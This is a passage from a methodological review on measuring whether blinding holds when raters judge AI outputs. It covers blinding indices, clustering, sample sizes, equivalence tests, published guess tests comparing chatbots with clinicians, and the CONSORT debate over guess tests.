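### Many guesses from a few raters

Ten cardiologists made all the guesses in this trial. AI evaluations also usually have a few raters who each read many outputs. One rater's guesses tend to resemble each other, so 200 guesses from ten people contain less information than 200 guesses from 200 people.

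Statisticians often describe this with an intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if guesses by the same rater are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 if they are all identical. If each rater makes *m* guesses, the number of guesses is worth only

total guesses / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose ten raters each guess the source of 20 steered answers, and ρ is 0.2. The 200 guesses are then worth about 42. Colford and colleagues faced this problem because members of a household shared a filter and could talk about it. They assumed a correlation of 0.60 within households and widened their interval for the James index accordingly, to 0.51–0.78.

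The problem is worst for the separate Bang values. A rater who calls everything "steered" gives 20 right answers for the steered condition and 20 wrong ones for the untouched condition, which can move both values a long way. The Simple index is less sensitive as long as every rater sees both conditions equally often, because the right and wrong answers then cancel out.

Clustering matters less when testing whether there is any leak at all. If the outputs carry no information about their source, shuffling their labels should make no systematic difference to the index. A team can therefore shuffle the labels among the outputs thousands of times, recalculate the index each time, and count how often it is at least as far from zero as the real value. Each output must keep all its guesses during the shuffle, so that ten people misled by the same odd answer don't count as ten separate pieces of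 evidence. If both conditions answered the same questions, the team should swap labels only within each pair of answers.

Estimating the size of a leak for raters in general is harder, because the estimate depends on how much raters differ. The team can repeatedly draw raters at random from its sample, keeping all of each rater's guesses together, and recalculate the index, though ten raters will give only a rough interval. He and colleagues report a resampled interval within ±0.2, but they describe no allowance for the small number of cardiologists. Their conclusion would probably still hold with such an allowance. Even if the cardiologists' accuracy varied by a large amount, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the interval around 0.08 would run from about 0 to 0.17.

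### More than two models

The Bang and Simple indices are designed for two conditions, but an evaluation may compare five chatbots. With *k* equally common models and compulsory guesses, a natural overall measure is

(accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

This is 0 at chance and 1 if every guess is right. With two models it equals the Simple index.

But an overall score can hide a serious leak. Suppose raters always recognise one of the five models and guess at random among the other four. Their accuracy is 40%, and the corrected score is 0.25. Comparisons involving the recognisable model are not blinded at all, while those among the other four are perfectly blinded, so 0.25 doesn't describe the blinding in either group.

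The team should therefore calculate an index for each pair of models it wants to compare. For models A and B, the index is the share of A's outputs that raters attributed to A, minus the share of B's outputs that they attributed to A. In the example, it is 1 when A is the recognisable model and 0 when neither is. The subtraction also corrects for raters who favour one answer. An LLM judge that attributes every text to GPT will be right about all of GPT's texts, but its index will be 0.

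### Raters who sort without naming

A pooled index can miss raters who sort the outputs correctly but disagree about which group came from which model, as in the first section's example. Calculating the index separately for each rater is the easiest safeguard. A rater who scores 100% on 200 answers and one who scores 0% have both sorted them perfectly, and neither result is plausibly due to luck.

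A more direct test is to show a rater two outputs and ask whether the same model wrote both. In half of the pairs, both outputs should come from the same model, and in the other half, from different models. The two outputs in each pair should answer different questions, or raters could infer that two answers to one question came from different models. The score is the share of same-source pairs that raters called "same" minus the share of mixed pairs that they called "same". Raters don't have to name the models, so a rater who can tell them apart but mixes up their names can still get a perfect score.

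The pair test is less sensitive to weak leaks than the test on single outputs. Suppose a rater identifies single outputs correctly with probability *a* and answers the pair question by making two such identifications. The rater is right about the pair if both identifications are right or both are wrong, so the pair score is (2*a* − 1)². For a rater who is right about single outputs 70% of the time, the ordinary index is 0.4 and the pair score is 0.16. A team should use both tests if it can, and it needs many more pairs than single outputs to detect a weak leak.

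### How many guesses are enough

If everyone has to guess and the guesses are independent and evenly split between right and wrong, the 95% confidence interval for a Bang index is about

±1.96/√*n*

where *n* is the number of guesses for that condition. To get an interval of ±0.2, a team needs about 96 independent guesses per condition, and for ±0.1 it needs about 384. The Simple index combines both conditions, so it needs only half as many in each. Landsman, Fillery and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size calculations for blinding assessment*, provide methods for planning either a precise estimate or a statistical test.

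Many studies use far fewer guesses and then take a non-significant result as proof that blinding worked. In *Enhancing the response inhibition skill of soccer players with repeated tDCS*, a trial of weak electrical brain stimulation, five of the 12 players who received the real treatment guessed correctly, four guessed wrong and three were unsure. This gave a Bang index of 0.08, with an interval from −0.40 to 0.57. The researchers concluded that blinding was successful because the interval included zero, but its upper end was nearly three times the usual cutoff.

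A test this small would miss most serious leaks. If 12 people must each guess, at least ten must be right for the result to be significantly better than chance. People who can identify the condition 70% of the time would reach that score only about a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of such trials, researchers would report that blinding had succeeded. A common rule for the James index has the same flaw, because it counts a blind as broken only if the whole confidence interval lies below 0.5. A small study with a wide interval will therefore nearly always pass.

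An *equivalence test* requires positive evidence that the blind held. Before collecting any guesses, the team sets a margin, the largest leak it will accept. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the index and concludes that the blind held only if the entire interval lies inside the margin. The interval is usually 90% because the method amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. If any part of the interval falls outside the margin, the test hasn't shown that the blind held, even if the interval includes zero.

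This takes more guesses than estimating the index does. With 96 guesses per condition and a margin of 0.2, a perfectly blinded study would pass only about a quarter of the time, because its estimate would have to be very close to zero. The table shows roughly how many independent guesses per condition would give such a study an 80% chance of passing.

| Margin | 95% interval as wide as the margin (Bang) | 80% chance of passing (Bang, one condition) | 80% chance of passing (Simple) |
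|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.3 | 43 | 95 | 48 |
| ±0.2 | 96 | 214 | 107 |
| ±0.1 | 384 | 856 | 428 |

The team must multiply these numbers to allow for clustering. "Don't know" answers pull the Bang index towards zero and narrow its interval, so a study could pass because its raters were reluctant to guess.

It is better to base the margin on the bias the team can tolerate than to use the customary 0.2. If raters score an answer one point lower when they believe it was steered, and the team can accept a bias of 0.1 points, the margin for the Simple index is 0.1. Chae and colleagues found a label effect of 0.43 points between "your own selection" and "another language model". With an effect of that size, an index of 0.2 would shift the comparison by less than 0.09 points. A team that has measured the label effect *L* for its own raters may therefore find that it can accept a fairly leaky blind,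 or that even a study within the usual cutoff leaks too much for the small difference it hopes to detect.

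## What have guess tests found in evaluations of AI outputs?

Researchers can truthfully call an evaluation blinded if they hid where the outputs came from, even if raters could work it out, so the term doesn't show that the blinding worked. *Response drift across frontier large language models* reports 29,140 ratings made "under blinded conditions". Each of its 47 participants rated 620 answers, which gave them many chances to learn a model's habits. Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, describe a "blinded human expert evaluation" in which 15 experts gave the researchers' own system the highest average scores of those compared.

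In guess tests of AI outputs, raters' accuracy has ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. The Simple index, with unsure answers split evenly, puts most of these results on one scale, where 0 means chance and 1 means every guess was right. When raters guess which of two outputs came from the AI, the equivalent is right guesses minus wrong guesses, divided by the number of pairs.

### Raters who recognised the AI's answers

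In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 70 questions about medicines. The researchers deleted giveaways such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and put the two answers in random order. The evaluators still identified ChatGPT's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 pairs, for an index of 0.99. Telling the answers apart took little expertise, since the evaluator who got 69 right had only one year of professional experience.

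The test was very easy. Every pair contained exactly one answer from ChatGPT, and the evaluators had also co-written the paper. ChatGPT's answers were much longer, with a median of 186 words against 77. They came from ChatGPT 3.5, an old model that made obvious mistakes, such as describing a brand of insulin as a painkiller. The evaluators preferred the physician's answer in 69, 68 and 70 pairs, so guessing that ChatGPT wrote the worse answer would have worked almost as well as recognising its style. The researchers did not systematically examine which features the evaluators relied on.

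Raters can also recognise an AI's answers even when they rate those answers about as highly as human ones. Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, collected 50 questions that had come up in radiation oncology clinics. Three senior specialists and a medically fine-tuned language model answered each question. Physicians then received the four answers in random order, without being told who wrote them. They rated each answer's quality, marked whether it could be harmful, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written it.

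The model's answers averaged 3.38 out of 5 for quality and the specialists' answers averaged 3.63, a difference that was not significant. Yet the physicians correctly identified 78% of the specialists' answers as human and 72% of the model's as AI-written.

These percentages correspond to 117 of 150 answers and 36 of 50, or 76.5% overall. The physicians attributed 72% of the model's answers to an AI but only 22% of the specialists' answers, which gives an index of 0.50. This is a serious leak, and the overall accuracy would have hidden it, because a physician who called every answer human would have been right 75% of the time with an index of zero.

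Length probably helped the physicians tell the answers apart. The model was instructed to be very brief, but its median answer was 35.5 words, compared with about 17 for the specialists. The physicians were also less likely to recognise a specialist's answer as human if it was longer. The size of this effect is unclear, because the paper reports it as an odds ratio of −0.07, and odds ratios can't be negative. The figure is probably a coefficient on the log-odds scale. Dennstädt and colleagues suspect that the physicians recognised the model by its longer answers and different style, and that this may have unconsciously biased their quality ratings.

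### Average accuracy close to chance

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, tested whether the public could tell ChatGPT from therapists. They wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy, such as one partner dismissing the other's depression, and collected responses to them from 13 therapists and ChatGPT 4.0. For each scene, 830 people in the United States read either a therapist's response or ChatGPT's, chosen at random, then rated it and guessed who had written it. They correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' responses and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, which gives an index of 0.07.

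The study's main statistical test doesn't measure leakage, however. It compared the two percentages with each other and treated a difference near zero as a sign that people couldn't tell the sources apart. But the difference would also be zero if everyone recognised every response. It measures whether people lean towards one answer, whereas leakage depends on how far the two percentages together exceed 100%. Some individual scenes show how misleading the difference can be:

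| Scene | Therapist's response recognised | ChatGPT's response recognised | Difference (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.6% | 53.0% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 64.9% | 63.2% | 2 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 63.5% | 75.3% | −12 | 0.39 |
| 11 | 33.2% | 48.9% | −16 | −0.18 |
| All 18 | 56.1% | 51.2% | 5 | 0.07 |

Scenes 10 and 13 have the same difference, but people were much better at telling the therapist's response from ChatGPT's in scene 13. In scene 11, they attributed the therapist's response to ChatGPT more often than they attributed ChatGPT's own response to it.

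The index was above 0.2 in four of the 18 scenes and below zero in five. Roughly 400 people read each response, so chance can't explain a spread this wide. The overall index of 0.07 averages scenes in which people tended to guess the source correctly, scenes in which they tended to guess wrong, and scenes in which their guesses were close to chance. It is the right figure for estimating bias in the overall comparison if the label effect is similar across scenes, but comparing the two responses to a single scene requires the index for that scene.

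These responses may also have been harder to recognise than ordinary ones. The therapists knew they were competing with ChatGPT and voted for the responses most likely to do well. The research team likewise chose the best of several ChatGPT responses, and ChatGPT's prompt mentioned the competition. ChatGPT's responses were nearly twice as long as the therapists', but length revealed the source much less than the two medical studies might suggest, perhaps because the public was less likely to know that a longer response probably came from ChatGPT.

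Participants gave an average rating of 29.5, on a scale from 5 to 35, to responses they attributed to a therapist, and 23.8 to those they attributed to ChatGPT. But they rated each response before guessing its source, so they may have attributed the responses they disliked to ChatGPT. Even if belief caused the entire gap, an index of 0.07 would have lowered ChatGPT's average relative to the therapists' by only about 0.4 points, and ChatGPT's average was 1.6 points higher.

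The best evidence of successful blinding comes from medical imaging. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, built an AI system that picks out the standard views from an ultrasound video of a newborn's brain and judges whether the brain is severely damaged. In a randomised trial, either the system or a junior radiologist prepared the material for each case. Three senior radiologists guessed which had prepared it, then made their own diagnosis. They guessed correctly 407 times and incorrectly 378 times, and were unsure 734 times.

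The index is 0.02. If all 1,519 answers were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.06, well within the customary cutoff of 0.2. The real interval is wider because only three people gave the answers. Of the definite guesses, only 52% were right, compared with 57% in the similar trial of heart scans in the previous section.

The paper gives a Bang index of 0.007 for the AI's material and −0.031 for the junior radiologists'. The minus sign appears to be a mistake, because the two indices would then imply more wrong guesses than right ones overall, whereas a value of +0.031 matches the reported totals.

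The task probably made blinding easier, because the system and the junior radiologists both chose still images from ultrasound videos, which left much less room for a personal style than writing an answer does. A weakness is that the senior radiologists guessed the source before making their diagnosis, so the question could have made them think about the source when they decided whether to change the original diagnosis. They changed 5.5% of the AI's diagnoses and 20.7% of the junior radiologists'.

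### Fewer right guesses than chance

Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, studied treatment plans for people distressed by flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. Each plan listed ten exercises, ordered by difficulty, in which the patient faces a feared situation. GPT-5 wrote 72 plans and specialists wrote 18. Three psychologists rated all 90 and were told that trainees had written them.

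After the ratings, the researchers revealed that an AI had written some of the plans. They then showed the psychologists 18 pairs, each with one plan by GPT-5 and one by a specialist for the same imaginary patient, and asked which was the AI's. The psychologists were right in 17 of 54 guesses, which gives an index of −0.37. The three psychologists got 10, 6 and 1 right out of 18.

Someone guessing at random would almost never score as low as 1 out of 18. This psychologist may have been able to tell the two kinds of plan apart but swapped their labels. If so, the blinding failed for this psychologist despite the low score.

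But the researchers always put GPT-5's plan at the top of the screen, so a psychologist who nearly always picked the lower plan would have got the same score without recognising anything. The number of right guesses is the number of times the psychologist picked the upper plan, so no score could separate recognition from a habit of choosing one position. The confidence ratings don't separate them either, since the psychologist who got one pair right was 57% confident on average, the same as the one who got six right. Randomly switching the positions would have solved the problem.

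Jonathan and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the psychologists expected AI to do worse and so guessed that the weaker-seeming plan was the AI's. The blinded ratings of the two sources were nearly identical, so psychologists guessing this way could easily have mistaken the specialist's plan for the AI's.

They also point out that no psychologist did significantly better than chance. With 18 pairs, that is weak evidence that the blinding worked. A psychologist needed at least 14 right answers to reach significance on the test used, and someone who could identify the AI's plan 70% of the time would get that many only about a third of the time.

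The cover story may have protected the ratings better than the guess test can show. Psychologists who believed that trainees wrote everything had no obvious reason to penalize a plan for being written by an AI. They could still have noticed two styles and come to prefer one.

The same research group had earlier used a similar design to evaluate plans that GPT-4 wrote for obsessive-compulsive disorder. According to Jonathan and colleagues, raters in that study identified the AI's plans 67% to 94% of the time and rated the experts' plans significantly higher. GPT-5 may write more convincing plans than GPT-4, but the two studies also covered different disorders. A team therefore can't assume that blinding will succeed or fail because it did in a similar study.

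### Three chatbots and a blind that supposedly held

The studies described so far compared AI with people, but Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, compared three AI models with one another, as many evaluations do. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 60 invented messages from orthodontic patients, once in English and once in Turkish. Gemini's Turkish answers often broke off mid-sentence. The researchers removed 48 of them before rating, which also removed an obvious clue that an answer came from Gemini. Three orthodontists scored the remaining 312 answers on six qualities, including empathy, accuracy and safety.

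Afterwards, each orthodontist saw 30 of the answers again and either named the model that wrote each one or said "unsure". They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time. Ozcan and Allaf compared these rates with the 33% expected by chance and concluded that "the blind held during scoring".

Of these percentages, 47% is fourteen out of 30, but 42% and 38% don't match any whole number of answers out of 30. Eleven right answers would be 37%, twelve would be 40%, and thirteen would be 43%. Leaving "unsure" answers out of the total could explain the mismatch, since 10 out of 24 is 42% and 10 out of 26 is 38%, but the counts aren't given, so this is a guess.

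If each orthodontist did judge 30 answers, about 38 of the 90 guesses were right, or 42%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 32% to 53%, before allowing for there being only three guessers. Corrected for chance among three models, the 42% becomes 0.13, with an interval of about −0.02 to 0.29. This is compatible with perfect blinding, but also with a leak well above the customary cutoff of 0.2, so by the standard of an equivalence test, the study has not shown that the blinding worked.

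The 33% benchmark is also uncertain. An orthodontist who said "unsure" a fifth of the time and otherwise guessed at random would be right only 27% of the time, which would make 42% much stronger evidence that the blinding failed. But Claude wrote 120 of the 312 answers, so an orthodontist who always guessed "Claude" would be right about 38% of the time without recognising anything. To correct for both problems, the researchers would need to report how often the orthodontists made each guess, including "unsure", for each model's answers.

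That table would also show whether one model was much easier to recognise than the others. Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, compared with 288 for GPT-4o and 265 for Claude. If the orthodontists recognised 70% of Gemini's English answers by their length and guessed at random among the three models for all other answers, their overall accuracy would be 42%, the same as in the study. The real guesses may have followed a different pattern, but the published percentages don't rule this one out.

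Answer endings could also have helped distinguish the models. While checking for answers that had broken off, Ozcan and Allaf counted those without closing punctuation. In English, 52 of Claude's 60 answers lacked it, compared with 19 of GPT-4o's and 16 of Gemini's, often because an answer ended in a list or a formatting mark. An orthodontist could have used this difference to sort the answers without knowing which model tended to omit the punctuation.

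The difference in length mattered for the study's main result. Longer answers received higher scores, with a correlation of 0.75 between word count and total score. Gemini came first among the English answers, but it fell to last when the researchers estimated what each model would have scored at the same length:

| Model | Average length (words) | Average score | Estimated score at equal length |
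|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 547 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| GPT-4o | 288 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 265 | 3.85 | 3.94 |

The adjusted differences were small and, taken together, not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). However, a second analysis, which accounted for all three models having answered the same messages, found Gemini significantly behind Claude after adjustment, by 0.065 points (*p* = 0.017). The evidence that Gemini lost its lead is therefore stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. Gemini no longer had significant advantages over Claude in empathy, comprehensiveness and personalisation, and it fell behind Claude on patient-centredness, which covers respect for the patient's own decisions.

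The adjustment doesn't explain why longer answers scored higher. The orthodontists may have liked long answers, or recognised Gemini and favoured it. Longer answers may also have been better, especially in comprehensiveness, which correlated most strongly with length (0.84). The pooled percentages don't help to judge whether recognition affected the scores, but separate guess-test results for each model could have.

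### Comparing the results

The table lists the six guess tests from most to least accurate. For Ozcan and Allaf, the index is accuracy corrected for chance among three models.

| Study | Task | Result | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | Physicians picked ChatGPT's answer from a pair | 209 of 210 right | 0.99 |
| Dennstädt and colleagues | Physicians judged whether answers came from a human or an AI | 153 of 200 right | 0.50 |
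| Ozcan and Allaf | Orthodontists named one of three models | About 42% right | 0.13 |
| Hatch and colleagues | The public judged whether responses came from a therapist or ChatGPT | 56.1% and 51.2% right | 0.07 |
| Lin and colleagues | Senior radiologists judged whether material came from an AI or a junior colleague | 407 right, 378 wrong, 734 unsure | 0.02 |
| Jonathan and colleagues | Psychologists picked GPT-5's plan from a pair | 17 of 54 right | −0.37 |

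This order doesn't rank how human each system seems, because picking the AI's output from a pair is easier than judging one output alone. The models also ranged from ChatGPT 3.5 to GPT-5, and the guessers differed in what they knew about what to look for. With so many differences between only six studies, we can't tell which difference determines whether blinding works. But the range of results does show that a team can't assume its blinding worked just because it removed the names.

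All the guessers were people, so the table contains no evidence about LLM judges. Five of the six tests asked them to tell AI from humans. Most people have some idea of how a chatbot writes, but fewer know how Claude's writing differs from GPT-4o's, and fewer still know what steering does to a text.

No published guess test appears to compare a steered model's outputs with the unsteered model's, or a fine-tuned model's outputs with those of the model it was made from. Dennstädt and colleagues used a fine-tuned model, but they asked physicians to tell it from human specialists.

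The existing results could overstate or understate how easily raters would tell the conditions apart in a steering study. A steered model and its unsteered copy produce similar text in most respects, so they may be harder to tell apart than a chatbot and a physician. Repetition or broken grammar could make them much easier to tell apart, but raters who have never heard of steering might not know which condition caused these faults. A steering study would therefore need both an ordinary guess test and the same-source pair test from the previous section.

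## What does a correct guess prove?

Patients may guess their treatment correctly because the blind failed or because the treatment worked, so correct guesses in a guess test don't prove that the blind failed. Someone whose headaches stop will suspect the drug, and someone whose headaches continue will suspect the placebo, even if the pills look, taste and feel identical. If the drug is effective, both will usually be right.

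In the letter *Turning a blind eye* (2004), the statistician Senn argues that people in a successful double-blind trial should be able to tell the treatments apart by their efficacy and by nothing else. In *Fishers game with the devil* (2014), he describes blinding as a protection against outcomes that depend on inessential features of a treatment. It therefore matters how people recognised the treatment, which a table of right and wrong guesses doesn't show.

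### Why CONSORT dropped the question

CONSORT is a checklist of what the report of a randomised trial should contain, and hundreds of medical journals support it. The 2001 version asked researchers how they had evaluated the success of blinding. Sackett (2007) points out in *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* that this item began with "if done", so it did not require researchers to run a test.

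The 2010 version removed the item. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, cite a lack of empirical evidence for the practice and "theoretical concerns about the validity of any such assessment". Under the new version, researchers should instead explain how they did the blinding and, where relevant, how similar the treatments were.

Six years earlier, the same three researchers had warned in another letter, *Turning a blind eye* (Altman, Schulz and Moher, 2004), that a patient's outcome might influence the guess. Blinding would then seem to fail more often in trials of treatments with marked effects, and readers who trusted guess tests would be most suspicious of trials of the most effective treatments.

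Sackett, a pioneer of evidence-based medicine, had met the problem in a stroke-prevention trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone. With four regimens, random guesses would be right for 25% of patients. The clinicians expected sulfinpyrazone to work better. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* that the clinicians therefore assumed that patients who did well were taking it. In fact, aspirin was more effective. The guesses reflected the clinicians' hunches and the patients' health, so if the hunches had been correct, equally good blinding would have seemed to fail. Sackett (2004), in a third letter under the same heading, concluded that asking for guesses at the end of a trial "confounds failures in blinding with successes in pre-trial hunches about efficacy".

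CONSORT 2025 still has no item on testing blinding. Its guidance, the EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, gives much the same reason: people often know the patient's outcome when they guess, so their answers may reflect failed blinding or a correct assumption about efficacy. But it encourages researchers who test blinding to report the full results and explain their limitations. Some specialists still want trials to run the test. *Methodological and reporting recommendations for clinical trials in Nutritional Psychiatry* recommends that trials assess blinding in everyone they blind, partly because patients report their own depressive symptoms.

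### Replies to the objection

Webster and colleagues think CONSORT was too quick to abandon guess tests. Beliefs about who received which treatment can bias the results if they differ between the groups, even when they come from mistaken hunches, but not if they are the same in both. A guess test is therefore useful for comparing beliefs between groups, as the Simple index does, rather than for counting correct guesses.

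This answers Sackett's objection better than Senn's, because an effective treatment also makes beliefs differ between the groups. A Simple index well above zero shows that the treatments differ in a way people can perceive, but not whether that difference is the intended one.

One way to find out is to ask people why they made their guess. Webster and colleagues imagine two patients who correctly guess that they are taking an antidepressant. One notices a dry mouth, realises that the pill is real, and then feels better. The other felt better before forming any view about the pill. Belief could explain only the first patient's improvement.

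Another option is to ask early, before the treatment has had time to work, so that participants can't guess from its effects. But *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* notes that a question asked straight after the procedure tests whether the sham was credible at that moment, not whether the blinding lasted. Webster and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between the results of asking six times and asking twice, so the exact timing may matter less than critics fear.

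*Assessment of blinding to treatment allocation in studies of a cannabis-based medicine* lists the factors likely to reveal the drug and examines whether each one affected the patients' reported outcomes, without using guesses. This addresses the bias more directly, but it can only cover the factors that researchers think of.

### Wishful thinking in a back-pain trial

*Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* (Gevers‐Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed a trial that collected guesses both early and late. In the trial, 98 people with chronic low back pain had 12 sessions of real or sham spinal manipulation over four weeks. The real treatment was a fast thrust to the spine, and the sham was a slower thrust to the buttocks.

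Their indices correspond to the following numbers of people who believed that they were getting the real treatment:

| When asked | Real treatment | Sham | Simple index |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first session | 42 of 49 | 40 of 49 | 0.04 |
| After two weeks | 37 of 49 | 38 of 49 | −0.02 |
| After four weeks | 38 of 49 | 35 of 49 | 0.06 |

This is the wishful thinking described earlier. Asking early is useful because the pattern was already present after one session, before a month of treatment could have produced it.

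Later in the trial, patients' outcomes may have shaped their beliefs about which treatment they were getting. By week four, about 91% of the sham patients whose pain had fallen by at least 25 points out of 100 believed their treatment was real, compared with 54% of the other sham patients. But the belief may also have reduced their pain, and Gevers‐Montoro and colleagues say they can't tell which came first.

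Participants in manual therapy trials don't always show wishful thinking. In *'Which treatment do you believe you received?'*, people in both groups tended to guess right at the first visit. The Bang indices were 0.50 for the real treatment and 0.37 for the sham, which gives a Simple index of about 0.4. Half of these participants had had spinal manipulation before, compared with 12.7% in the other trial, and that experience may have helped them recognise a sham.

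*Participant's treatment guesses and adverse events in back pain trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a meta-analysis by Freed and colleagues of 40 back-pain trials published between 2000 and 2019. According to Gevers‐Montoro and colleagues, the meta-analysis does not suggest that wishful thinking is common. A review of this kind can compare the guesses in each trial with the size of the treatment effect, but a link between them would be hard to interpret, because poor blinding may exaggerate effects and very effective treatments may lead to more correct guesses.

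### Raters who recognise honesty

The objection applies equally to model evaluations. Raters who know that steering is meant to make a model more honest can infer the condition from how honest the answers are. Most of their guesses may then be right even if steering has no other effect on the text.

Asking early doesn't help here, because raters see the behaviour as soon as they read a finished answer. But the team can apply the treatment where its intended effect cannot appear, which is rarely possible in a drug trial. It can give both models questions that an honest and a dishonest model would answer the same way, such as a request for a week of dinner ideas, and run the guess test on those answers. If raters still recognise the steered model, they must be using something other than honesty.

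These neutral questions should call for answers about as long and open-ended as those in the main study. In the classifier experiments described earlier, models were much harder to identify when they rewrote a given text than when they gave advice, so a test on short, constrained tasks could miss a leak. The same raters should take the test after they finish scoring, when they have had time to learn the steered model's habits. Even then, correct guesses on neutral questions are stronger evidence of a leak than wrong guesses are that the blinding worked, because steering may damage answers to the study's own questions more, making the steered model easier to recognize there.

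The reasons raters give for their guesses can help locate the leak. Two coders who don't know which guesses were right can sort the reasons into those about honesty and those about side effects such as repetition. They should code the reasons for wrong guesses too. Suppose raters cite honesty for 60 guesses and repetition for another 60. If 33 of the honesty guesses and 54 of the repetition guesses are right, repetition is the better clue to the condition, even though raters cite both equally often. Stated reasons can mislead, so this evidence is only suggestive.

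The team can also collect guesses from people who don't score the answers, so that no guess is based on the guesser's own score. A rater who has just given an answer 9 out of 10 for honesty has an obvious reason to guess "steered". Webster and colleagues describe a medical version, in which a professional who knows the procedure watches a video of it and guesses which treatment the patient received. Separate guessers can still recognise honesty, however, so they should see answers to the neutral questions as well. They are also looking for the source, so they may notice more than the scoring raters did.

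A guess based on an answer's honesty can still bias its rating. A rater who decides from one frank sentence that the answer came from the steered model may read the rest more generously or give it a higher score for fluency. The checks above can show that side effects didn't reveal the condition, but the team still needs to know how much a rater's belief about the condition changes the score.

### From an index to a bias

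The bias formula in the first section follows from a simple model of a rating:

rating = *Q* + *L* × *B*

*Q* is the score that the rater would give with no belief that the answer was steered, and *L* is the amount that such a belief adds. *B* is 1 if the rater believes the answer was steered, 0 if the rater believes it was untouched, and ½ if the rater is unsure. The average of *B* is *p* for the steered answers and *q* for the untouched ones, so the gap between their average ratings is

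(average *Q*, steered − average *Q*, untouched) + *L* × (*p* − *q*)

The part in the first brackets is what the team wants to measure. The rest is spurious and equals *L* times the Simple index. If *L* is 0.5 points, the spurious gap is 0.04 points for an index of 0.08, as in the trial of AI heart scans, and 0.25 points for an index of 0.50, as in the radiation oncology study.

The index can't exceed 1, so the bias can't exceed *L*. If steered answers score 0.8 points higher and *L* is 0.5, raters' beliefs can't explain the whole gap, even if they identify every answer. A team that has measured a small *L* on its own task may be able to defend a large result without a guess test.

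This assumes that believing an answer was steered adds the same amount to every rating. It might instead add 0.5 points to steered answers but only 0.1 to untouched ones, perhaps because raters who expect honesty give more credit to answers that show it. If raters then believed that 70% of the answers in each set were steered, the Simple index would be zero, but the belief would still raise the average rating of steered answers by 0.28 points more than that of untouched ones.

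The formula also assumes that the quality being rated did not cause the beliefs. A rater may score an answer without thinking about its source, and use the score to guess the source only when the team asks. That guess counts towards the index even though no belief affected the rating, so the formula overstates the bias.

The same problem affects estimates of *L* that compare ratings of answers raters guessed were steered with ratings of the rest. If raters guess "steered" when they see an honest answer, some or all of the difference in ratings comes from a difference in honesty. The label experiments described earlier avoid this problem because they keep the text the same. Medical researchers can't do the same with a patient's recovery while they change what the patient believes.

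### Comparing answers with the same guess

Another approach is to analyse the ratings separately for each guess. Arandjelović proposed this in *Assessing Blinding in Clinical Trials* (NeurIPS 2012). He objected to passing or failing a trial by whether a blinding index crosses a threshold, since one patient's answer can change the verdict. He would instead compare treated patients with control patients in each of three groups: those who believe they had the treatment, those who believe they were controls, and those who are unsure. A statistical model then combines the three comparisons into one estimate of the treatment's effect.

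He tested the method on simulated trials. In one, 100 of 200 patients received a treatment with a true effect of 0.1, and the other 100 were controls. Believing they had the treatment raised patients' outcomes by 0.2, and believing they were controls lowered them by 0.2. In each group, 60% of patients were unsure, and the rest guessed right three times as often as wrong. An ordinary comparison of the two groups estimated the effect at 0.141, while the new method gave 0.107.

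The formula for bias applies well to this simulation. The two beliefs are 0.4 apart and the Simple index is 0.2, so an ordinary comparison should overstate the effect by 0.08 on average. The single simulated trial overstated it by only 0.041, presumably because of chance.

But the simulation leaves out the problem that CONSORT raised. Arandjelović fixed each patient's belief before drawing the outcome, so only beliefs could affect outcomes. In a real trial, outcomes may also affect beliefs. The method also needs people in both groups who made the same guess, so it would have had almost nothing to compare in the study where evaluators picked out ChatGPT's answer 209 times out of 210.

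The back-pain trial shows how much the choice of groups matters. Gevers‐Montoro and colleagues split patients by whether their guess was right. Average pain was 26.9 points lower with the real treatment than with the sham among patients who guessed right, but only 3 points lower among those who guessed wrong.

It is tempting to conclude that belief produced most of the effect. But these comparisons set people with opposite beliefs against each other. When everyone has guessed right, the treated patients believe in their treatment and the sham patients don't, so any benefit of belief adds to the gap. When everyone has guessed wrong, it reduces the gap. Regrouping the same patients by what they believed gives a different picture:

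| Patients | Average pain, real treatment | Average pain, sham | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed treatment was real | 15.5 | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Believed treatment was a sham | 19.5 | 42.4 | 22.9 |
| Everyone | 16.4 | 28.2 | 11.8 |

The real treatment now does better in both belief groups. If belief lowered pain by the same amount in everyone, that amount would be about 12 points, half the difference between 26.9 and 3. Multiplying it by the Simple index of 0.06 shows that belief would account for only 0.7 of the overall 11.8 points.

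A constant effect of belief looks doubtful, however, because belief was associated with a difference of 4 points in the real group and 20 in the sham group. The unusual patients are the 14 in the sham group who believed they had the sham. They may have felt more pain because of this belief, or formed it because they were still in pain. Gevers‐Montoro and colleagues warn that grouping patients by something that happened after randomisation may have introduced selection bias.

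### How grouping by guess can mislead

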